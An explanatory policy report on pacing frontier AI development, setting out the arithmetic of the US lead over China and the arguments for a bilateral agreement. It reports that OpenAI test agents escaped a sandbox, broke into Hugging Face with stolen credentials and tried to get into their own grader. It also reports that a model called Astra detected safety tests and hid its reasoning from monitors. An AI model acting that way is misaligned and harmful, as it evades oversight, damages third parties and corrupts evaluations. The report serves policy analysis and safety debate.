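# US-China cooperation on AI safety and the time it could buy for pacing frontier AI

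## What pacing means and why China limits it

Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which the most capable AI models improve, without stopping their training altogether. The term "frontier AI" covers both these models and the companies that build them. The main American companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In the second half of 2026, several of their leaders publicly supported pacing because they thought AI was gaining abilities faster than anyone was learning to control it. But Chinese developers are some months behind and will overtake these companies if they slow too much.

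### What counts as pacing

A pause is a full stop, for a time, to training more capable models. Pacing is milder. For Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, training and technical progress continue, while companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. (Aligning a model means training it so that its behavior matches what its developers intend.)

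Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared AI development to driving a car in a comment that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. In his comparison, pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not adding a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. Eth's driver keeps the present speed, but Amodei wants capabilities to improve more slowly than they do now. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) covers both views by defining pacing as running frontier research and development below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. Its example is a cap on the compute that companies use for research. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes mainly from advanced chips.

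Companies can also hold a finished model back from the public for longer to test it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes this from pacing, because delaying a release does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the company. Companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release, according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A model may therefore be helping to build the next one before the public can use it.

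### AI that builds AI

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which becomes "full" when no human work is needed. The fear is that each generation of models could design the next faster than people could design it or check the result. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors.

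To gauge how near the full version is, Fist and Khan divide AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. The evidence on engineering is stronger. Evaluators measure the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long the tasks would take a person, and Fist and Khan say this length doubles about every seven months. On taste, they cite a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers given a similar five to seven days. The gap is large, but the comparison covers only one problem and two people.

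METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, projects in a simple forecast that over 99% of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is aiming for a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. Fist and Khan think a dramatic acceleration in AI progress becomes more likely as automation nears completion, but they caution that shortages of compute or data could hold progress to its current rate even as machines do more of the work. They add that skill in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier ones. An acceleration would be dangerous in biology, for example, because AI can already design working viral genomes and faster progress would leave less time to prepare defenses against an engineered virus.

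### The attack on Hugging Face

The second reason was an event in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, step by step) can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work and had placed them in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet.

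According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in network software, gaining higher privileges and reaching a machine with internet access. They then turned to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for possible solutions to the test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems with stolen credentials and further exploits. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the incident to its own testing.

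Early reports described the agents' aim as stealing the answers. METR's August 26 investigation showed the agents working as a group. According to the account of the investigation in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, they targeted machines unrelated to their assignment, sacrificed copies of themselves for the group, and tried to get into the program that was grading them.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That timetable is his judgment, and the essay gives no calculation to support it. His claim that the problem extends beyond OpenAI has better support, because Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have reported similar though less complex incidents. OpenAI's own list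 of incidents has also grown. Parrack includes a German software wiki and a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia among that summer's targets, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned agent activity.

### The July statement and the three steps

On July 28, days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of frontier companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that the world might need more time, that it had no tools for gaining it, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down first.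 Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the companies shared this view, believing that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

By the evening of publication, only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn. But many senior people signed, including Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the text as companies.

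The statement attracted this range of signatories partly because it committed them to so little. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought having a plan was better than responding to a crisis in panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wanted the laboratories to design the pacing mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean something much milder than what many signatories fear. Dean Ball of OpenAI, another signatory, thought participation by the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

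Amodei turned the request into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12. When others proposed slowing down in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could have used the time. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show the failures researchers need to study. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

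The plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside body such as METR ongoing access like that of an employee. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the institutions they oversee. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and has since begun working with such evaluators.
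2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to restrain their own development may break antitrust law, so this step needs government help. The New Indian Express describes the remedy as an antitrust waiver.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, China above all, on matters ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei stresses the difficulty of checking that the other side complies.

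Within 48 hours, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the proposal. Altman also committed OpenAI to admitting independent evaluators, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That commitment means more than the endorsements, because a company gives up little by supporting a slowdown that binds its rivals equally. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Beijing saw the proposal as Cold War thinking.

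### Part 2 and Anthropic's own delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) turns from coordination to law. He again rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He instead proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He wants federal law mostly to set minimum requirements that American states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about state laws and liability but doubts Amodei's broader strategy, because a company that races to build the most powerful AI in order to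 set a good example also draws its rivals into the race.

The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. Congress would require a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it to build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. People would have time to study each model before it was used to build its successor.

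Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days, it will not use a newly trained model that advances the frontier to work on future models, except for safety research. The company also delayed pretraining its next model (pretraining is the first, large-scale stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January fell short. Anthropic has also stopped general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. By the definitions above, the first two measures are pacing, while the third is a hold on finished models.

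Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But if Anthropic alone delays, it loses much of its position while everyone else remains free to continue. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18.

A law would deal with that problem inside the United States, but it would give officials great power over the technology. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticized the plan for this reason. He argued that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the regulators, and that rules written for companies with large legal teams would protect incumbents. But even a well-made American law would not bind a Chinese developer.

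### Why China sets the limit

Chinese developers are short of compute, which Anthropic calls the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. This is partly because US export controls restrict the export and sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The think tank Brookings names limited capital as another constraint, particularly for startups. Amodei wants the export controls tightened. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to refuse sales of chips and equipment, and to act against smuggling and against remote access to data centers outside China.

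Chinese companies make up some of the difference by learning from the leaders. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes far less work than building the same abilities from scratch. ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind. Drafting covers every way a follower gains from the leader's work: distillation, published methods, specialized training data bought later at lower prices, and theft.

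Many Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face last year, according to figures cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). An American limit on the pace of AI development would not stop people from using models they have already downloaded, and developers cannot recall those models.

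None of this would limit pacing if a Chinese lead were harmless. Amodei argues that it would be gravely dangerous because projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would take alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects avoided an alignment failure, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that this danger is more asserted than demonstrated, since drones require factories, minerals and trained units as well as a good model. Bauschard also finds it contradictory to warn that advanced AI may escape human control and then assume that it would obey Beijing. These are good objections to the claimed size of the danger, but they do less to remove the limit on pacing, which will hold in practice for as long as American leaders believe in the danger. Trump expresses that belief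 as "whoever wins AI wins".

How long the United States can pace therefore depends on its lead, the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Suppose the lead is six months, and US companies drop to half speed while Chinese developers keep theirs. After a year the two are level, and American models are six months later than they would have been. That year is the pacing window, the period for which the United States can develop at reduced speed before it loses its lead. On these assumptions, it cannot delay its models by more than its lead without falling behind. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, yet in Part 2 he put the lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. He had already described this limit in the first essay, in a passage that Zilan Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. He wrote that any slowdown by democracies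 "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", and that if they slow by more than that, the Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

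## The argument that cooperation buys time

If Chinese developers slowed down too, the United States could pace for longer without losing its lead. This argument for cooperation rests on five premises:

1. Extra time before AI reaches critical levels of capability lowers the risk of a disaster.
2. The United States cannot slow by more than its lead without falling behind China.
3. Falling behind China would be gravely bad.
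4. An agreement would slow Chinese developers as well as American ones.
5. The two governments could reach such an agreement and keep it.

Someone who rejects any of these has little reason to seek an agreement for the sake of time. For people who accept all five, the importance of an agreement depends on how long they think safety work will take. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI will develop, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, concludes that international coordination is probably necessary. Amodei says little about such coordination in Part 2, which Lifland takes to mean that he expects a domestic slowdown to be enough.

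The section on forms of cooperation examines how much an agreement would slow AI development in China. The sections on existing agreements, incentives, Chinese views, verification and export controls help answer whether the two governments could reach an agreement and keep it.

### From a lead to a delay

A little algebra shows how much an agreement could add. Count progress in months of development at full speed, and let the United States start L months ahead. From then on it develops at speed s and China at speed c, where 1 means full speed and 0.5 means half speed. After t months the United States has reached L + st and China has reached ct. China draws level when the two are equal, which gives the pacing window:

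window = L / (c − s)

In each month of the window, the United States falls 1 − s months behind the schedule it would have kept at full speed. Multiplying this by the length of the window gives the delay, which is the extra time safety researchers get before American models reach a given level:

delay = L(1 − s) / (c − s)

The cases in this table all start from a lead of seven months. They are illustrations, not forecasts.

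| Case | US speed (s) | Chinese speed (c) | Pacing window | Delay gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US slows by a tenth, no agreement | 0.9 | 1 | 70 months | 7 months |
| US halves its speed, no agreement | 0.5 | 1 | 14 months | 7 months |
| US stops, no agreement | 0 | 1 | 7 months | 7 months |
| US halves its speed, agreement slows China by a quarter | 0.5 | 0.75 | 28 months | 14 months |
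| Both halve their speed | 0.5 | 0.5 | no limit from the lead | 6 months for every year it lasts |

Without an agreement, the United States can delay reaching a given level of AI capability by at most seven months without falling behind China, because that is the length of its lead. Chinese developers working at full speed would reach that level on the same date whether or not the United States slowed down. The United States could use the seven months all at once by stopping, or spread them over almost six years by slowing slightly.

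An agreement helps by slowing Chinese developers. The delay available to the United States then equals its lead plus the time Chinese developers have fallen behind their own schedule. At three-quarter speed for 28 months, they fall seven months behind, so with the seven-month lead the delay is 14 months. Under an agreement, the delay also depends on how sharply the United States slows. If it stopped outright while China continued at three-quarter speed, China would draw level after 9.3 months. The delay would be only that long because the Chinese slowdown would have had so little time to add up. If both countries slow to the same speed, China never draws level and the lead no longer limits the delay.

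Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. If the United States halved its speed from a seven-month lead, a 12-month delay would require Chinese developers to go at no more than about 79% of full speed for two years, and a 24-month delay would require no more than about 65% for four years. Without an agreement, the United States would have to lengthen its lead to gain that time. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That lead would provide the time Amodei wants only if the United States were willing to use all of it.

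The United States probably would not be willing to give up its whole seven-month lead. If it stopped pacing when the lead had shrunk to three months, it could use only four of the seven. Halving its speed while China continued at full speed would then give a window of eight months and a delay of four months. If China slowed to three-quarter speed, the window would be 16 months and the delay eight months.

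Nobody has settled how large this reserve should be. Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be and found that none had a clear answer. Qian thinks US policy implies "the larger, the better", and Amodei himself wants the lead to be as large as possible to give democracies breathing room. But if the reserve grows whenever the lead does, there is never any time to spare for slowing down. An official who already regards seven months as the minimum would accept a slowdown only if China slowed at least as much.

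### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula has separate speeds for the two countries, but Chinese speed depends partly on American speed because Chinese developers learn from American models. When the frontier slows, they have less to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think, and that the United States could perhaps regulate without an agreement. If Chinese developers dropped to three-quarter speed for this reason alone, the United States would gain the same 14 months as from a treaty. An agreement would then add less time than the table suggests, since part of the Chinese slowdown would happen anyway.

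Full speed may also increase as AI takes over more of the research. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, gives the example of a company that pauses for a month. Today its rivals would get about a month ahead. If a rival's AI could do all the research, with thousands of copies running around the clock, the rival could do several months' worth of work in that time. Likewise, if Chinese developers automated their research while American companies held back, a three-month reserve could disappear much sooner than the formula predicts.

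A country that has lost its lead may be able to win it back. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this could make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. After using up its lead, the United States could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute, or use more and pull ahead again. This makes a mistake about the length of the window less harmful. However, Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of a lead overnight by copying American models or stealing their weights (the trained parameters).

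Pacing may not slow a company much. OpenAI has lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, according to Parrack, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. In the formula, a company's real speed under pacing would then be closer to 1 than its policy implies. The company would lose less of its lead but also gain less time.

In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, a government pacing frontier AI would not know exactly how many months it had left, which is a good reason to hold some in reserve.

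### Whether extra time would make AI safer

In 2023, Amodei saw no use for extra time, but he now thinks researchers could learn a great deal from studying current models. He also thinks society needs more time to deliberate about how people use the technology. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time to run AI companies with fewer mistakes, align models with human values, test them for longer, and advance interpretability, the science of understanding what happens inside a model. Because frontier companies are not on track to withstand espionage by a determined government, Parrack would also use the time to improve their security, which would protect the lead as well.

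Safety testing still needs much work. OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a safety test, according to 80,000 Hours, so its good behavior proved little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning after learning that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Researchers could use extra months to develop tests that a model cannot recognize, but this would help only if companies were willing to act on the results.

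People who want to slow down disagree widely about how long the work would take. Amodei estimates a year or two and Lifland many years, though neither gives a calculation. Lifland does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), even if AI speeds up the safety research. Mowshowitz accepts that careful engineering solves most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate for what is coming. Even a year or two would be hard to get without China's cooperation, given the size of the US lead.

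The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that slowing helps at all. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 km/h does not avert the danger, because the driver still does not know where the edge is and needs to stop. This is a good objection to a slowdown in which nobody learns anything. Amodei argues that researchers can use the time to learn more about where the dangers are, so the dispute is about how quickly they can do so.

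The measures that Anthropic has adopted would buy little time. In the AI Futures Project's model, the company's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because its other research continues in the meantime. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. Waiting periods would cause longer delays. If developers kept to Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland stresses that these are medians of wide distributions, and that the estimate for the longer wait rests on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers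 every incremental improvement to a model.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide an extra year or two. Their figures fit Lifland's, but the two sets of figures are not independent evidence because they come from the same model.

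A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Days of delay don't measure the effect of that move. Still, the estimates show that producing the delays in the table would require slowing all of development for six weeks, not just halting one part of it.

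Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a general delay to AI could mean more such deaths. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, therefore warn against slowing AI lightly, but they support preparing the means to do so in case the risks prove serious. People could still use existing models during a slowdown, which would reduce the loss. Semafor's *View* argues that current capabilities would be enough for years of innovation and economic growth, given more data centers. The piece discusses the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years to put safeguards in place.

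An agreement would also have to come soon enough. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 and knows of no plan that would make it likely to go well that soon. If timelines are that short, each month of delay is worth more, but a treaty that takes years to negotiate would come too late.

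### How bad a Chinese lead would be

Amodei feared a Chinese lead well before he proposed pacing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he described China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". The New Indian Express quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

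In its May paper, Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove that need. China has already used facial recognition and biometric data on a large scale in Xinjiang, and it exports such technology to other autocracies. Anthropic also expects the country that builds the most advanced systems to shape the rules for their use.

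The military argument is that a government could put a new AI capability into service within weeks. The Chinese army already buys DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also points to its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. With access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

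Anthropic also fears that a close race would weaken safety in both countries, because companies would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate. It thinks Chinese safety practice is already worse. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. In a US government test using a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the claim that Chinese models have had weaker safeguards against misuse, but they do not show which country's companies are more likely to lose control of a model, and the summer's most serious known incidents involved OpenAI.

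The argument about repression depends more on how capable AI has become than on which country is ahead. A government does not need the world's best models to watch its own citizens. If China trailed by seven months, it would still get models good enough for automated repression seven months after American companies did. An agreement that slowed both countries would postpone this, but an American slowdown alone would not.

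The military argument depends on who is ahead, but Bauschard asks what the lead would be in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other had more AI in its factories and vehicles, and an American company could take first place in September and lose it to a Chinese one in October. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if China could attack American infrastructure in ways the United States could neither detect nor recover from. Mythos Preview is a better example of this than Amodei's drones, since attackers can use a software flaw as soon as they find it, without building factories. The harm from a Chinese lead of a few months would depend on how quickly defenders got a comparable model and repaired their systems.

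Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run many more of them. Parrack puts the US advantage in compute at about nine to one, enough to run several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still have more AI workers everywhere else. If China used half its compute for research and an American company matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for deployment as China. Anthropic agrees that having the best model does not settle the contest, but it draws the more worrying conclusion that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster across its economy and security services. It also considers the word "race" misleading because there is no finish line after which one side has won. If so, a brief Chinese lead would be a serious setback for the United States but not a final defeat.

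A large American lead could bring its own dangers. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed US companies were close to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work). Anthropic, by contrast, thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

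Other critics think losing control of an AI system, whichever country builds it, is a greater danger than a Chinese lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Like Amodei, he thinks falling behind would be bad, but he would risk more of the lead and would pause before there is an agreement.

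Most campaigners for a pause do not want the United States to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes the activist group PauseAI, which wants a treaty that China also signs. It also quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. If both countries slowed equally, the United States would keep its lead, so people could support the agreement without deciding how bad a Chinese lead would be. They would still have to decide how large a reserve to keep in case China broke the agreement.

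## How long the US lead is and what it depends on

The examples above use a lead of seven months, the average that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found for 2023 to 2025. Other estimates range from three to nine months, partly because researchers compared different models at different times. How long the United States could pace without an agreement depends not only on the length of the lead but also on how much Chinese developers rely on American progress. If they rely on it heavily, they will slow down when American companies do, and the United States could pace for longer.

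### Estimates of the lead

Epoch AI rates models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. For each day, Epoch measures the gap as the time since the best American model last scored the same as or lower than that day's best Chinese model. It treats models within one point of each other as equal. The gap was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat OpenAI's GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4 came out. Every model at the frontier throughout the period was American.

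Most later estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate.

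Two estimates cover only cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on specific hacking tasks and, as The Decoder reports, on simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index limited to cyber skills.

| Source | Comparison | Date | Lag |
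| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general ability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| AISI | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | December 2026 | 93 days |

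Some of the difference comes from the timing of releases. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so an average over three years includes long waits that a single measurement may miss. At the end of 2025, for example, no Chinese model had beaten OpenAI's o3, which was then about eight months old. A measurement taken soon after a strong Chinese release would show a much shorter lag.

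The US lead can also look very different when measured in points on an index instead of months. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed one on September 1. By November the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the increase in the gap came from changes Artificial Analysis had made to its tests since September. But an 18-point gap is consistent with a three-month lag if American models gained most of those points within the three months.

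Estimates of the lead also depend on the choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring all models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. Once most good models score near the top of a test, it can no longer show how far apart they are. Mozilla's estimate avoids this problem by using task length, but Mozilla advocates for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. The estimate also assumes that people use the models on large rented systems. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out that the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top. That is a serious drawback for a small business but much less serious for a government with its own data centers.

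AISI found that the cybersecurity gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Barry's figure is a little higher than AISI's, but he assessed a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, with different tests. The two results therefore don't show that the gap widened again between July and October. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, judged that the earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but behind the American frontier.

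All of these comparisons leave out models that companies have finished but not released. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while some evidence suggests that Chinese developers release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the US lead, raising Epoch AI's estimate from seven months to nine. The two months are a personal estimate, but counting unreleased models surely lengthens the lead.

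The lead may now be growing. In November, Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that it could reach nine months because the US government had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad and American companies had made distillation harder. Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, had reportedly postponed releases because it lacked chips. Seven months is still a reasonable middle estimate, but anyone planning a slowdown would have to consider that the lead could be as short as three months or as long as nine.

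### How much Chinese developers gain by following

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat. The skier may sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If the comparison is right, Chinese developers would slow down when American companies did.

The Institute for Progress has tried to put a number on this dependence. ChinaTalk sets out its estimate, which has four steps:

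1. The top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months.
3. Evidence on distillation, including DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, suggests that it recovers about 6.5 of those months for China.
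4. This leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, which is close to what the benchmarks show.

Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so by these figures each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Distillation is then worth two doublings, or four times the compute. 80,000 Hours likewise compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Distillation saves so much because a follower can train on solutions that the leaders' models had to find by trial and error. The leaders rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly and learns from its successes. American companies now spend more than half their compute on this and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. In one case of distillation, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6%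 to 45.8%.

Chinese companies collect such examples on a large scale. Anthropic found that five of them had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho notes that about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) are enough to distill R1, and that China's MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

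ChinaTalk estimates that the total benefit of drafting is somewhat more than 6.5 months, because followers also gain in other ways. Leading companies pay high prices for new datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring). A company that waits a few months may get the same material for a tenth of the price. Followers also learn what is possible. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several other companies built their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

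The estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on the 16-fold ratio, and other people count compute differently. At 3.25 months per doubling, Parrack's figure of 3.5 times for a leading American company would give a lead of about six months without any distillation. That is roughly the observed lead, so distillation would have contributed almost nothing. Parrack's nine-to-one estimate for the two countries as a whole would give a lead of about ten months, of which distillation would have closed three or four. The Institute's figures also don't add up if unreleased models make the true lead nine months. In that case, either distillation recovers only four months or the compute advantage is worth more than 13.

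The evidence on distillation is patchy. Ho compared distilled models with ordinarily trained ones and found that matching a distilled model without distillation would take several times as much compute on a test of difficult science questions, but hundreds of times as much or more on a mathematics test. Smaller distilled models also keep much less of the original model's ability. On the science test, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model of nearly the same size 62.1%, and a much smaller one 33.8%. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation can be worth several times the compute across a broad range of skills, though probably not ten times. This fits the Institute's fourfold gain. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that without distillation the gap could almost double.

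### Slowing down without an agreement

In the summer of 2026, *America First*, a Substack essay, made an early version of the case for the United States slowing down alone. It argued that if Chinese progress follows American progress, pacing American models might be enough to slow AI worldwide without a treaty. The essay described this as speculation without much evidence. In December, ChinaTalk used the Institute's figures to examine two ways the United States might slow down.

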